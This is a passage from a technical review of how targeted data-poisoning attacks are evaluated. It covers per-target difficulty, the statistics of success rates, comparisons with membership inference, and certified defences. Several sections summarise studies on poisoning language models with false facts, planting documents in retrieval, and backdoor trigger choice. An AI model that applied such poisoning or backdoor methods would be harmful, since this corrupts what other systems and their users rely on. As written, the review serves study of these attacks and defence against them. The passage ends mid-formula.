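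Churina and colleagues list the most and least resistant questions in nine set-ups, which differ in model size, learning rate and share of false texts. One question was among the five most resistant in all nine set-ups, and two others were among the least resistant in eight. Chance alone would almost never produce this much agreement between set-ups.

However, the ranking uses the model's preference between the two answers, not how far poisoning changed it. Some questions may rank low because the model only slightly preferred the correct answer before poisoning. Each question also has only one false answer, and that answer may matter more than the fact itself. For example, a question about what rubber object hockey players hit was among the least resistant in seven set-ups. The correct answer was "puck" and the false one was "ball", but some of the false texts describe street hockey, where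 players often do use a ball.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show how much the apparent differences between targets depend on the number of false statements. They trained models on false statements about capital cities, then tested whether the models preferred the true or the false capital. With 500 false statements per country, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (a case is one country in one training run). With 1,000 statements, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of comparisons.

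Even at the lower dose, the successful and failed attacks differed less than the count suggests. In the smaller model, the preference for the true capital (the difference in log-probability per token) fell from 18.4 to 0.15 where the attack failed and from 16.4 to −0.30 where it succeeded. The failed cases started with a slightly larger margin, which could explain why they ended just above zero. The count combines countries and runs, so it can't show whether the attack failed on the same countries each time.

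Success also depends on how the experimenter questions the model. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks one of eight cities using the model's yes-or-no answers. At the higher dose, Gemma-2-9B preferred the false capital in 98.6% of direct comparisons, but its answers led to that city in only 13.4% of games, compared with 3.1% after truthful training.

They also found differences between prompts when they trained a model on real misinformation, using Facebook posts that exaggerated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They gave the model 12 prompts after each of three separate training runs. The false claim about arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. It appeared in 7 of 9 answers to requests for a public briefing and in 8 of 27 answers to other prompts. The runs also differed, with the claim appearing in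 2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers, so a single run could have given a misleading rate.

An attacker can also plant false documents among those a model searches before answering, without changing its training data. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compares six models under five such attacks. Several open models often repeated the planted answers, while GPT-5-mini mostly declined to answer. The paper reports averages for each model and question set, so it doesn't show whether every attack fails on certain questions.

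### Common facts and rare concepts

The findings conflict on whether rare targets are easier to corrupt. Rarer objects were easier to corrupt in text-to-image models, but Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found something similar without an attack. In all four language models tested, when researchers updated one fact, related facts about popular subjects were more likely to go from correct to incorrect than those about obscure subjects.

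The difference may come from the clean data that competes with the poison. When an image model is trained from scratch, the same training run includes many clean examples of a common concept. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, the model had seen most of its clean evidence for a common fact in earlier training, and the new texts covered only the 52 facts. Clean evidence from earlier training may protect less than clean evidence seen alongside the poison. No one has tested this explanation by varying both how common a fact is and how much clean text about it appears alongside the poison.

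### Why backdoor results don't answer the question

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in a systematic review that most poisoning attacks on language models use a trigger. The attacker can pick a phrase that rarely appears in clean data, so the poison has little clean evidence to outweigh. If the target is a fact or an image that the attacker can't change, there may be much more clean evidence to outweigh.

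Xu and colleagues left backdoors out of their study because how hard a backdoor attack is depends largely on its trigger. The Tesla results support that decision. On Llama-3-8b, a common polite word was one of the least effective triggers, at 7 points, and an unusual word that didn't fit the sentence was the most effective, at 97 points.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models of different sizes, even though larger models train on more data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studied false claims that users introduce through feedback, also found that the absolute number of poisons mattered most. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded 73% of the time, but the model had agreed with the false claims 34% of the time before poisoning.

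Both results describe how the required number of poisons changes with the amount of training data or the size of the model. Neither shows how it changes from one target to another. The number could be constant across model sizes for each false fact, yet be 50 documents for one fact and 5,000 for another.

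## What does an average over random targets hide?

An average over random targets estimates how likely an attack is to succeed on another target drawn the same way, but it doesn't show how much that likelihood differs between targets. Researchers began drawing targets at random because early papers had tested so few combinations of classes that nobody knew how well the attacks would work on others.

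### From fixed classes to random targets

For victim models that retrain every layer, Shafahi and colleagues attacked planes with poisoned frogs and birds with poisoned dogs, using 30 random targets for each combination. They ran the second combination to check that success did not depend on the classes. But with 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has one of about 13, so the check could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. In their appendix, they describe the attack on birds as more successful.

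*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tested only attacks that try to get a frog classified as a ship. It used 50 frog images as targets and altered the same five ship images for each one. If those five happened to make unusually good poisons, they would inflate the results for all 50 targets. A caption describes one noisy frog image as "probably an outlier" and so easier to attack, but the charts give only success rates over all the frogs.

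Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised both papers for fixing the classes, using small samples and running every trial on the same pre-trained models. In their benchmark, they drew the target, the poison class and the images to alter at random for each trial, and fixed the random seeds so that they tested every attack on the same draws. They ran 100 trials per setting, except when training from scratch on TinyImageNet, where their resources allowed only 25.

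They wrote that success rates "change dramatically under random class pair sampling". Their appendix gives this comparison for two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope (the attack that surrounds the target with poisons):

| Attack | Original classes | Random classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| Convex polytope | 83% | 88% | 5 points |

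The 12-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The 5-point difference is about equal to its standard error and could easily be chance. "Dramatically" seems too strong for either, especially next to the effects of other changes that Schwarzschild and colleagues tried. When they switched the victim to ResNet-18, for example, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4%. The original classes were also harder than random ones, so the early papers had not made their attacks look better by choosing easy classes.

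The choice of classes can still matter. The table covers two combinations, and success was so high that there was little room for differences. In the later CIFAR-10 experiment by Xu and colleagues, changing only the poison class shifted the average by up to 26 points.

Geiping and colleagues also drew their cases at random, but used ten and trained eight victim models on each poisoned dataset. They acknowledged that some targets and some class combinations are easier to poison than others, and said that testing all of them would take too much computing. They kept the cases used for tuning the attack separate from those used for the final results.

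Ten random draws will rarely represent ten classes evenly. The ten CIFAR-10 targets that Geiping and colleagues used include three cars but no birds, deer, horses or ships. Birds, horses and ships were among the hardest classes to attack in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so this draw may have slightly favoured the attacker. Geiping and colleagues reused the same ten cases to compare methods, which makes the comparisons fairer, but any bias in the draw affects all of the results.

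Xu and colleagues object to averaging over random targets because this mixes easy targets with hard ones. Their objection is fair if a paper reports only the average, but random sampling doesn't cause the problem. An experiment with random targets can also measure how much the targets differ, as long as it tests each one more than once.

### Two attacks with the same average

Let $p$ be the true success rate of a target-class pair, and let $m$ be the mean of $p$ over all pairs. If an experimenter draws a pair at random and runs one trial, the trial succeeds with probability $m$. Its outcome, counted as 1 or 0, has variance $m(1-m)$, which splits into two parts:

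$$
m(1-m)=\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]+\operatorname{Var}(p)
$$

$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ add up to $m(1-m)$, because the first equals $m-\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ and the second equals $\mathbb{E}[p^2]-m^2$. The first is the within-target variation, the chance differences between trials on the same pair, and the second is the between-target variation. The average ASR, $m$, determines their sum but not the size of each.

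Suppose two attacks both have an average ASR of 79%. The uniform attack succeeds 79% of the time on every pair, so all the variation in its results comes from chance in training. The all-or-nothing attack always succeeds on 79% of pairs and never on the other 21%, so all the variation is between pairs.

The uniform attack could succeed on any target, but it would have a 21% chance of failing each time the victim retrained on the same poisoned data. The all-or-nothing attack would always fail on about a fifth of the pairs and always succeed on the rest, however many times the victim retrained.

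The planes that Xu and colleagues attacked lie somewhere in between. A rough approximation of their histogram assigns a true success rate of 100% to the 58.67% of pairs that always succeeded, 70% to the 23.89% in the middle and 20% to the 17.44% at the bottom. The 70% and 20% are guesses at the group averages, not published values. Under this approximation, the mean is 78.9%, close to the measured 78.94%, and differences between targets account for 0.089 of the total variance of 0.167, or 53%.

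Now suppose an experimenter tests 100 random pairs once each. Under all three distributions, each trial has a 79% chance of success, so the expected result is 79 successes, give or take about 4. The three give exactly the same probabilities for every possible set of results, so no statistical analysis could tell them apart. A second trial on each pair would:

| Result of two trials on the same pair | Uniform | Approximated planes | All-or-nothing |
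|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 62% | 71% | 79% |
| One succeeds | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| Neither succeeds | 4% | 13% | 21% |

The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses a new random case for each of its 100 trials. This gives a good estimate of the average success rate, but the results for a single victim network can't show how much the targets differ. The smaller experiments of Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues, who retrained on each poisoned dataset, reveal more about those differences.

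### Eighty training runs on ten targets

Repeated trials reveal differences between targets, but they improve the precision of the average less than the same number of independent trials would. Suppose an experimenter draws $n$ pairs at random and runs $k$ trials on each. Every outcome has variance $m(1-m)$. Two trials on the same pair share $p$, so their covariance is $\operatorname{Var}(p)$, while trials on different pairs are independent.

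There are $nk$ outcomes, and $nk(k-1)$ ordered ways to choose two different trials on the same pair. Adding up the variances and covariances and dividing by $(nk)^2$ gives the variance of the estimated average, $\hat m$:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat m)=\frac{m(1-m)}{nk}\,\big[\,1+(k-1)\rho\,\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}
$$

The standard error is the square root of this. Statisticians call $\rho$ the intraclass correlation and the factor in square brackets the design effect. It is 1 if all pairs have the same success rate, and $k$ if each pair either always succeeds or always fails, in which case repeating a trial adds no information.

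With the approximated planes, $\rho$ is 0.53. For ten pairs with eight trials each, the design effect is $1+7\times0.53\approx4.7$, and the standard error is 9.9 points. Treating the 80 trials as independent would give 4.6 points, less than half the correct value. The 80 training runs estimate the average about as precisely as 17 runs, each on a different pair.

The approximation ignores two effects that work in opposite directions. Chance makes observed success rates more spread out than true ones, and correcting for this alone would lower $\rho$ to about 0.46 and the standard error to 9.4 points. True success rates also vary within each of the three groups, and accounting for this would raise both figures.

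The same variance can be written as

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat m)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{nk}
$$

More trials per pair shrink only the last term. With ten pairs, even an unlimited number of trials would leave a standard error of 9.4 points. This table applies the approximated planes to the designs that researchers have used:

| Design | Used by | Training runs | Standard error |
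|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pairs, 1 trial each | Shafahi and colleagues | 30 | 7.5 points |
| 50 pairs, 1 trial each | *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* | 50 | 5.8 points |
| 10 pairs, 6 trials each | Huang and colleagues | 60 | 10.1 points |
| 10 pairs, 8 trials each | Geiping and colleagues | 80 | 9.9 points |
| 100 pairs, 1 trial each | Schwarzschild and colleagues | 100 | 4.1 points |

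Thirty runs on 30 pairs give a more precise average than 80 runs on ten pairs. But the designs with 30 pairs, 50 pairs and six trials all drew their targets from fixed classes, so their standard errors apply only to those classes.

With a standard error of 10 points, two teams could publish very different success rates for the same attack by chance alone. Among the approximated planes, 17.44% of pairs are hard, so an experiment with ten random pairs has a 15% chance of including no hard pairs, in which case the average success rate would be about 91%. The chance of drawing four or more hard pairs is 8%, and with exactly four the average would be about 63%.

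### Which population the average describes

The right size for the standard error depends on what the experimenter wants to know. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that whether to adjust for clustering depends on how researchers sampled their data or assigned treatments. Two-stage sampling, for example, calls for the adjustment, because researchers first draw some clusters from a larger population and then draw units within each. A poisoning experiment with random targets fits this description, with pairs as the clusters and training runs as the units.

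In the example, the standard error is 9.9 points when estimating the attack's average success rate on pairs in general. It is 3.1 points when estimating the average for these ten pairs alone, because only randomness in training matters. Treating all trials as independent gives 4.6 points, which would be right only for an experiment with 80 different pairs.

Geiping and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating a success rate for each of their ten cases and basing the standard error on how much those rates differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, describes an equivalent method for questions that come in related groups. For every pair of results in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the mean, then adds these products to the variance for independent results. When results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products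 are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

The published standard errors let us estimate the design effect in real experiments. Each row below covers the same ten cases, with eight trials per case and a 1% poison budget. ConvNet is a small six-layer network.

| Attack and victim network | Average ASR | Published standard error | If 80 trials were independent | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
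| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 86.25% | 9.43 | 3.85 | 6.0 |
| Gradient matching, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 3.87 | 3.35 | 1.3 |
| Bullseye polytope, ConvNet | 78.75% | 7.66 | 4.57 | 2.8 |
| Feature collision, ConvNet | 52.50% | 12.85 | 5.58 | 5.3 |
| MetaPoison, ConvNet | 35.00% | 11.01 | 5.33 | 4.3 |
| MetaPoison, ResNet-18 | 42.50% | 8.33 | 5.53 | 2.3 |

All six design effects are above 1, and three are above 4. Each is a rough estimate because it is based on only ten cases. Still, large differences between targets are evidently not limited to the planes in Xu and colleagues' study or to gradient matching.

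Gradient matching on ConvNet has an average success rate of 86.25% over ten cases, but in one of them the attack never flipped the target. This follows from the average and the standard error, because only one set of ten results fits both: seven cases succeeded in all eight trials, one succeeded in seven trials, one in six and one in none.

Geiping and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million images, but could train only one model for each of their ten cases. They report an 80% success rate against ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.05%. That is eight successes in ten trials, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

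The 900 pairs of Xu and colleagues involve only 100 planes, so the standard error of their average success rate, 78.94%, depends on how alike the nine pairs of each plane are. It would be about 1 point if they were no more alike than pairs of different planes, and about 3 points if all nine had the same success rate. The actual standard error must lie between these, but the published histogram doesn't show where.

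### Comparing attacks on the same targets

When two attacks are tested on the same targets, they can be compared by taking the difference in their results on each target. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions. If the same targets are hard for both attacks, the variation between targets partly cancels out, and the difference between the attacks' average success rates is more precise than it would appear from their separate standard errors.

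However, this requires the results for each pair, which papers rarely publish. Gradient matching scores 7.5 points higher than bullseye polytope on ConvNet, with standard errors of 9.4 and 7.7. That difference would be fairly good evidence that gradient matching is the stronger attack there if it did slightly better on nearly all ten cases, but not if one or two cases produced the whole difference.

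The small TinyImageNet test in the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues has the same problem. Bullseye polytope beat gradient matching there, reversing their ranking, but only by 11 successes to 8, out of 25 trials each. The strongest evidence for bullseye polytope would be if it had succeeded on the same eight targets as gradient matching and on three others. Even then, two equally strong attacks would produce a 3–0 split in one direction or the other a quarter of the time, so the reversal may be chance.

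An average over victim networks can hide as much as an average over targets. The benchmark's 26% success rate for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 is the mean of 45% against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues made the poisons using six networks, two of each type, success against VGG11 rose to 35%. So an attack on a target may fail against one network only because the poisons were made for another.

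### What eight trials show about one pair

Testing each pair eight times is enough to show that pairs differ, but it gives a poor estimate of each pair's success rate. A pair with a true rate of 70% succeeds in all eight trials with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%. After eight successes in eight trials, the lower 95% confidence limit on the true rate is 69%, and after eight failures the upper limit is 31%.

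Many of the 528 plane pairs that always succeeded probably have true rates below 100%. A pair with a true rate of 90% has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row. Similarly, a pair with a true rate of 50% has a 36% chance of an observed ASR below 40%. The histogram gives a good idea of how many pairs are easy and how many are hard, but it is less reliable for identifying which ones.

Geiping and colleagues report gradient matching on ResNet-18 twice, apparently with the same settings and the same ten cases, with averages of 91.25% and 90%. The 91.25% average has a standard error of 6.14 points, which is possible only if eight cases always succeeded, one succeeded six times and one three times. The 90% average has a standard error of 3.87 points, which is possible only if every case succeeded at least five times, so the case with three successes in the first experiment must have had at least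 five in the second. The averages barely differ, but anyone looking for resistant targets would have found one in the first experiment and perhaps none in the second.

### Successes that need no attack

Even a clean model assigns some targets to the poison class, and an average ASR may count these as successes. If the experimenter draws the poison class at random from the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the chance that a clean model predicts it is one-ninth of the model's error rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues report an accuracy of about 95% for a clean ResNet-18, so a random choice of target and poison class would count as a success without any attack about 0.6% of the time. In their transfer-learning setting, where accuracy is about 80%, this would happen 2.2% of the time.

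Errors that a model would make without poisoning hardly matter for an attack that succeeds 90% of the time, but they can account for most of a very low success rate. With models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded in 4 of 300 benchmark trials and convex polytope in 2. Clean models would produce about two successes in 300 if the targets include images that they misclassify, and Schwarzschild and colleagues don't mention excluding such images. These two attacks may therefore have had no effect in that setting.

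With only two classes, any target that the clean model already misclassifies counts as a success for the attack. The dog-or-fish classifier of Shafahi and colleagues was 99.5% accurate before poisoning, so it probably already misclassified about five of the targets in their 1,099 successful attacks.

The problem could be larger in the main experiment of Xu and colleagues, because half of its images are the ones clean models most often get wrong. For this reason, they removed 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs before comparing poison classes. A single clean model could rule out at most 1,000 pairs, one per image, but the count fits the rule in their 2025 version, which drops a pair if any of 100 clean models assigns the image to the pair's poison class. Many of the 1,135 pairs may therefore succeed without an attack only once in 100 trainings.

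They don't apply this exclusion throughout the paper:

| Result of Xu and colleagues | Treatment of successes that need no attack |
|---|---|
| Histogram of 900 plane pairs | No exclusion mentioned |
| Images with the highest and lowest EPA, trained from scratch | No exclusion mentioned |
| Hardest and easiest poison class for each true class | 1,135 pairs removed |
| Poison classes compared within each image | All 36,000 comparisons included |
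| Correlations for 200 random planes | No exclusion mentioned |
| Transfer learning | Only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training |

Even if clean models always misclassify an image, each of them gives it only one of the nine poison classes, so its success rate without an attack, averaged over all nine, can't exceed one-ninth, or 11.1%. The gap between images of planes with high and low EPA was 47 points, so errors by clean models can't explain at least 35 points of it.

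That limit doesn't apply to experiments with only one or two poison classes. In the tests on VGG-13 and TinyImageNet, each rate seems to come from four images and one poison class. If clean models already classified one of those images as the poison class, that image alone could add 25 percentage points to the rate without any attack.

Removing every pair that clean models sometimes get wrong also introduces bias. Many of these pairs are probably easy to poison, since the target already resembles the poison class. By dropping them, Xu and colleagues probably removed many real successes along with the false ones, and made the attack look weaker in that analysis than it was over all 9,000 pairs.

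Huang and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly by recording how unpoisoned models labelled the same ten birds they attacked, and showing those labels beside the poisoned models' labels. Unpoisoned models mostly labelled the birds "bird", while models trained with 1% of the data poisoned mostly labelled them "dog". Their charts of success against poison budget also include a budget of 0.001%, which is half an image and so amounts to no poison. Readers can therefore see how often these targets would have been misclassified without poisoning, and no targets have to be discarded.

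## Is the worst case the hardest target or the easiest?

Xu and colleagues propose testing attacks on the hardest targets instead of averaging over random ones. They argue that security guarantees concern the worst case, so an attack that succeeds only on easy targets "does not reflect the real threat". They suggest ranking the test set by EPA and reporting the ASR for the top few per cent of images. Gradient matching looks much weaker by this measure. Its ASR is 47% against high-EPA planes, compared with 79% against the first 100 planes in the test set.

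But the hardest target is the worst case for the attacker. The defender's worst case is the easiest target to flip, because a security guarantee has to hold even when the attacker picks the weakest point. An attack's failing half the time on the most resistant planes does not protect the vulnerable ones. Xu and colleagues partly accept this, since they also advise defenders to protect the images with the lowest EPA first. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but the argument from worst-case security supports only the advice to defenders.

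Hard targets are still useful for finding the limits of an attack, and only they can show which of two attacks is stronger when both flip nearly every ordinary target. The single worst case doesn't help with this, because the lowest success rate observed for gradient matching on a single pair is 0%, and most other attacks would probably get the same score. Reporting the top few per cent by EPA avoids this problem, but the result is another average, over a group chosen by a score that barely predicts success among ordinary planes.

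Hard targets are most misleading in tests of defences. A defence that did nothing, tested only on high-EPA planes, would leave the attack with a 47% success rate. That defence would look better than one that cut the attack's success rate on low-EPA planes from 94% to 60%.

### Three kinds of attacker

Which success rate matters depends on how much choice the attacker has.

An attacker with a fixed target can't switch to an easier one. In the luggage example, the bag is already packed and has to pass as safe, so the relevant success rate is the one for that target-class pair. The average is a reasonable guess only until someone knows which bag it is. If the attacker would accept any wrong label, the relevant rate is the highest among the possible poison classes.

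**An attacker who can choose any target** might want to embarrass a company by making its model fail once, on anything. This attacker cares about the highest success rate over all pairs. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, that rate is close to 100%, since attacks on 528 of the 900 plane pairs succeeded in every trial. The number of poisons needed for the easiest targets is more informative. Against the ten lowest-EPA images, 50 poisons succeeded 70% of the time, although clean models may already have made some of those errors.

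**An attacker with a few acceptable targets** might be a smuggler who owns three bags and can use any of them. What matters is the best pair in that small set. In the three-group approximation of the plane results, 58.67% of pairs always succeed, so the chance that at least one of three random pairs does is

$$
1-(1-0.5867)^3\approx 0.93
$$

The same approximation gives the following figures for other numbers of acceptable pairs:

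| Acceptable pairs | Chance that at least one always succeeds | Average success rate of the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | 93% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 99.6% |

So having even a few pairs to choose from helps the attacker a great deal. The table assumes that the pairs are independent draws, but three similar bags would not be independent. If all three were always equally difficult, choosing among them would not help.

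The attacker also has to find the best pair. An attacker who knows the victim's training set and architecture can do this by attacking their own models. Eight trials on each of three pairs would take 24 training runs, or up to 40 hours at the speeds Xu and colleagues report. They acknowledge that their scores could reduce the computation this search takes, but consider the added risk small because attackers could always test targets by brute force. EPA would mainly help someone searching thousands of images for a few very easy ones.

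### When targets really are random

The plain average is the right figure when the reasons for attacking a target have nothing to do with how easy it is to flip. Suppose many retailers each try to get one competitor's email blocked, and choose the competitor for commercial reasons. An average over similar emails estimates what share of these attacks the spam filter's operator should expect to succeed. The average would be too low if retailers tested their attacks first and gave up on the resistant emails.

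The attacker knows the target even when it is chosen at random. Learning theory usually assumes that the training data and the test example are independent. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies what happens when this assumption fails because the attacker tailors the training data to a known test example. To estimate the average, an experimenter therefore has to make new poisons for every random target instead of testing one poisoned model on many random images.

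### The same dispute in privacy research

Privacy researchers have had a similar argument about membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A correct guess could reveal, for instance, that someone was a patient in a medical study. Many papers reported the attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where random guessing scores 50%.

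Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to judging attacks by average accuracy and gave two hypothetical attacks as an example. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is dangerous, because it exposes a few users with certainty.

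Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which treats a low loss as a sign that the model trained on an example. The attack was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 model, but it was right on only 48% of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. They therefore recommended reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members), such as 0.1%.

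Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, pointed out that this is still an average over people. They imagined a "name and shame" defence that announces whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset $D$ of $|D|$ people, any attack on it satisfies

$$
\text{true-positive rate}\;\le\;\text{false-positive rate}+\frac{1}{|D|}
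$$

The more people the evaluator includes, the safer this defence looks, yet the person it names is fully exposed throughout.

Real models show a milder version of this. Using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, Aerni and colleagues measured how often an attack could identify each image as a training member at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack identified 4% of members overall, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The average for the 500 most exposed images was only 63%. The most exposed images included mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual ones, such as a boat on land.

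Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues proposed a test that needs only 64. They insert 500 mislabelled images that are about as exposed as the worst natural image, and measure the attack on those alone. With this test and better attacks, they found that earlier evaluations of five privacy defences had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten.

This work supports the criticism that averages hide the extremes. But its worst case is the most exposed person, who corresponds to the easiest target in poisoning. The same dilution occurs in poisoning experiments, where adding resistant pairs lowers the average ASR without making any vulnerable pair safer. Researchers who test poisoning defences could also adopt the remedy by using a set of targets about as easy to flip as the most vulnerable natural ones.

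In membership inference, a low average hides a few exposed people. A poisoning average hides a few exposed targets only when the attack is weak, as bullseye polytope was in the benchmark tests with CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. For gradient matching on planes, which averages 79% success, most pairs are exposed and the average hides the minority that are resistant.

The two attacks also require different amounts of work. Someone with a finished model can run membership inference on everyone, whereas a poisoner has to choose targets before training and make poisons for each. Poisoning also has no real equivalent of a false accusation in membership inference. The closest is a target that the model assigns to the poison class without any attack, which is rare for randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pairs.

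Privacy researchers haven't settled on one measure either. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate when false accusations are the more harmful error, a different measure when missed members are, and balanced accuracy when both are about equally harmful.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate does not account for how rare members usually are. Suppose an attack correctly flags 4% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 98% of its flags are correct. If one in 1,000 is a member, only 4% of its flags are correct. At that rarity, even a flag on the most exposed CIFAR-10 image would be correct only half the time.

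The worst case a defender should plan for is the easiest target among those worth attacking. An easy target is a threat only if someone would gain by making the model misclassify it, and perhaps nobody cares how the model labels a particular photograph of a frog.

### Certificates for single predictions

A defender can try to prove that a prediction would survive a certain amount of poisoning, instead of estimating how vulnerable the target is. Earlier guarantees covered accuracy over the whole test distribution, which still allowed an attacker to flip the prediction on one chosen example. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) argued that people applying for loans or parole need a guarantee for their own case. They gave each test example its own certificate, a number of training labels that an attacker could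 change without changing the prediction.

Their method imagines training on many noisy copies of the dataset, in which each label flips at random with probability $q$, and letting the resulting models vote. If there are two classes and the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes, the prediction can't change as long as the attacker flips no more than $r$ labels, where

$$
r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}
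$$

With $q=0.45$, a prediction tolerates 1 flipped label if its winning share is 60%, 25 if the share is 90%, and 80 if it is 99%. For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate a safe estimate of $p$ without training all the noisy models. On a task of telling dogs from fish, 81.3% of test images were provably still classified correctly under an attack strong enough to reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

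They suggest that the certificate also covers clean-label attacks, because altering an image until it no longer fits its label is like changing the label. That seems too broad, because the proof compares training sets with the same images and different labels, while a clean-label attacker changes the images.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) also covers altered images. It splits the training set into $k$ separate groups, assigning each image by a rule that depends only on that image, and trains one classifier on each group. The classifiers then vote on each test image. Adding or removing a training image affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

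Here are two made-up frog images, each with the votes of 50 classifiers. Ties go to the class listed first in the dataset, where the order is frog, ship, truck.

| Target | Votes for "frog" | Votes for "truck" | Votes for "ship" | Votes to change for "truck" to win | Votes to change for "ship" to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady frog | 31 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Contested frog | 24 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

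For the steady frog, "frog" leads "truck" by 19 votes. Each changed vote can shrink the lead by two, so the certificate is 19/2 rounded down, or 9 changes. After 9 changes, "frog" still wins by 22 to 21. For the contested frog, the certificate is only 1. Altering an image counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two groups. The steady frog is therefore certified against four altered images, and the contested frog against none.

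The ordinary certificate covers a switch to any other class. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calculates a separate certificate for each outcome an attacker might want, as in the last two columns of the table. The contested frog could become a truck after two changed votes but needs 12 to become a ship, because "ship" has to overtake both rivals. Separate certificates fit targeted poisoning better because they give a number for each target-class pair.

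Ghitu and Wicker apply the method to language models, where the unwanted outcome is a particular word or phrase. In one setting, they certify that an AI agent won't make a specified harmful tool call even if an attacker changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. The method is slow because every model in the ensemble has to process each request.

On CIFAR-10, the guarantees cover far fewer poisoned images than attacks usually use. With 50 classifiers, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against nine additions or removals, equivalent to four altered images. A 1% poison budget allows 500 poisoned images. Even without an attack, the ensemble is only 70% accurate, because each classifier learns from a fiftieth of the data. With 250 classifiers, accuracy falls to 56% and the median certificate to five additions or removals.

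Wang and colleagues show that if their lethal dose conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so a better method may not be able to do much more. Certificates are probably also smallest for low-EPA images, where defenders need them most, because classifiers trained on small groups of training data are likely to disagree about those images.

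### Why a low certificate does not prove that an attack will work

A certificate is a lower bound on how much poisoning it takes to flip a target. A high bound proves that the prediction is safe under the certificate's assumptions, but a low bound may only mean that the proof was too weak to establish a higher one.

The proof for partition voting assumes that one changed training image can make a classifier vote for any class the attacker chooses. Often it can't, particularly if the image has to keep its correct label and change only slightly. An attacker would also have to place effective poisons in enough different groups. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

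The certificate also applies only to the voting ensemble. If the defender uses an ordinary network trained on all the data, a certificate of 1 doesn't mean two poisons would flip that network's prediction, and a certificate of 20 doesn't guarantee that the prediction would withstand 20 poisons. Certificates might still rank targets by difficulty, which researchers could check by comparing each pair's certificate with its ASR against an ordinary network.

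Some newer methods address part of this gap. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect poisoning can have on a model trained by gradient descent. Its guarantees are sound but may be incomplete, so a prediction it can't certify may still be safe. Gupta and colleagues give both a lower and an upper limit on the true number, because the victim wants to know how low it could be and the attacker wants to know how high.

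*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* goes furthest, with certificates that are both sound and complete for ordinary training. If the method proves that no certificate exists, some permitted poisoning changes the result, at least for the training data order that the proof assumes.

### Finding the target after training

Certificates have to allow for every possible attack, but a defender can instead look for signs of an attack that has already happened. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that an attacker with few poisons needs them to have a strong effect on the target. A target should therefore have an unusual number of highly influential training examples, while most test examples have many weak influences and few strong ones.

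They estimate the influence of training example $i$ on a test example by comparing their gradients at several points in training:

$$
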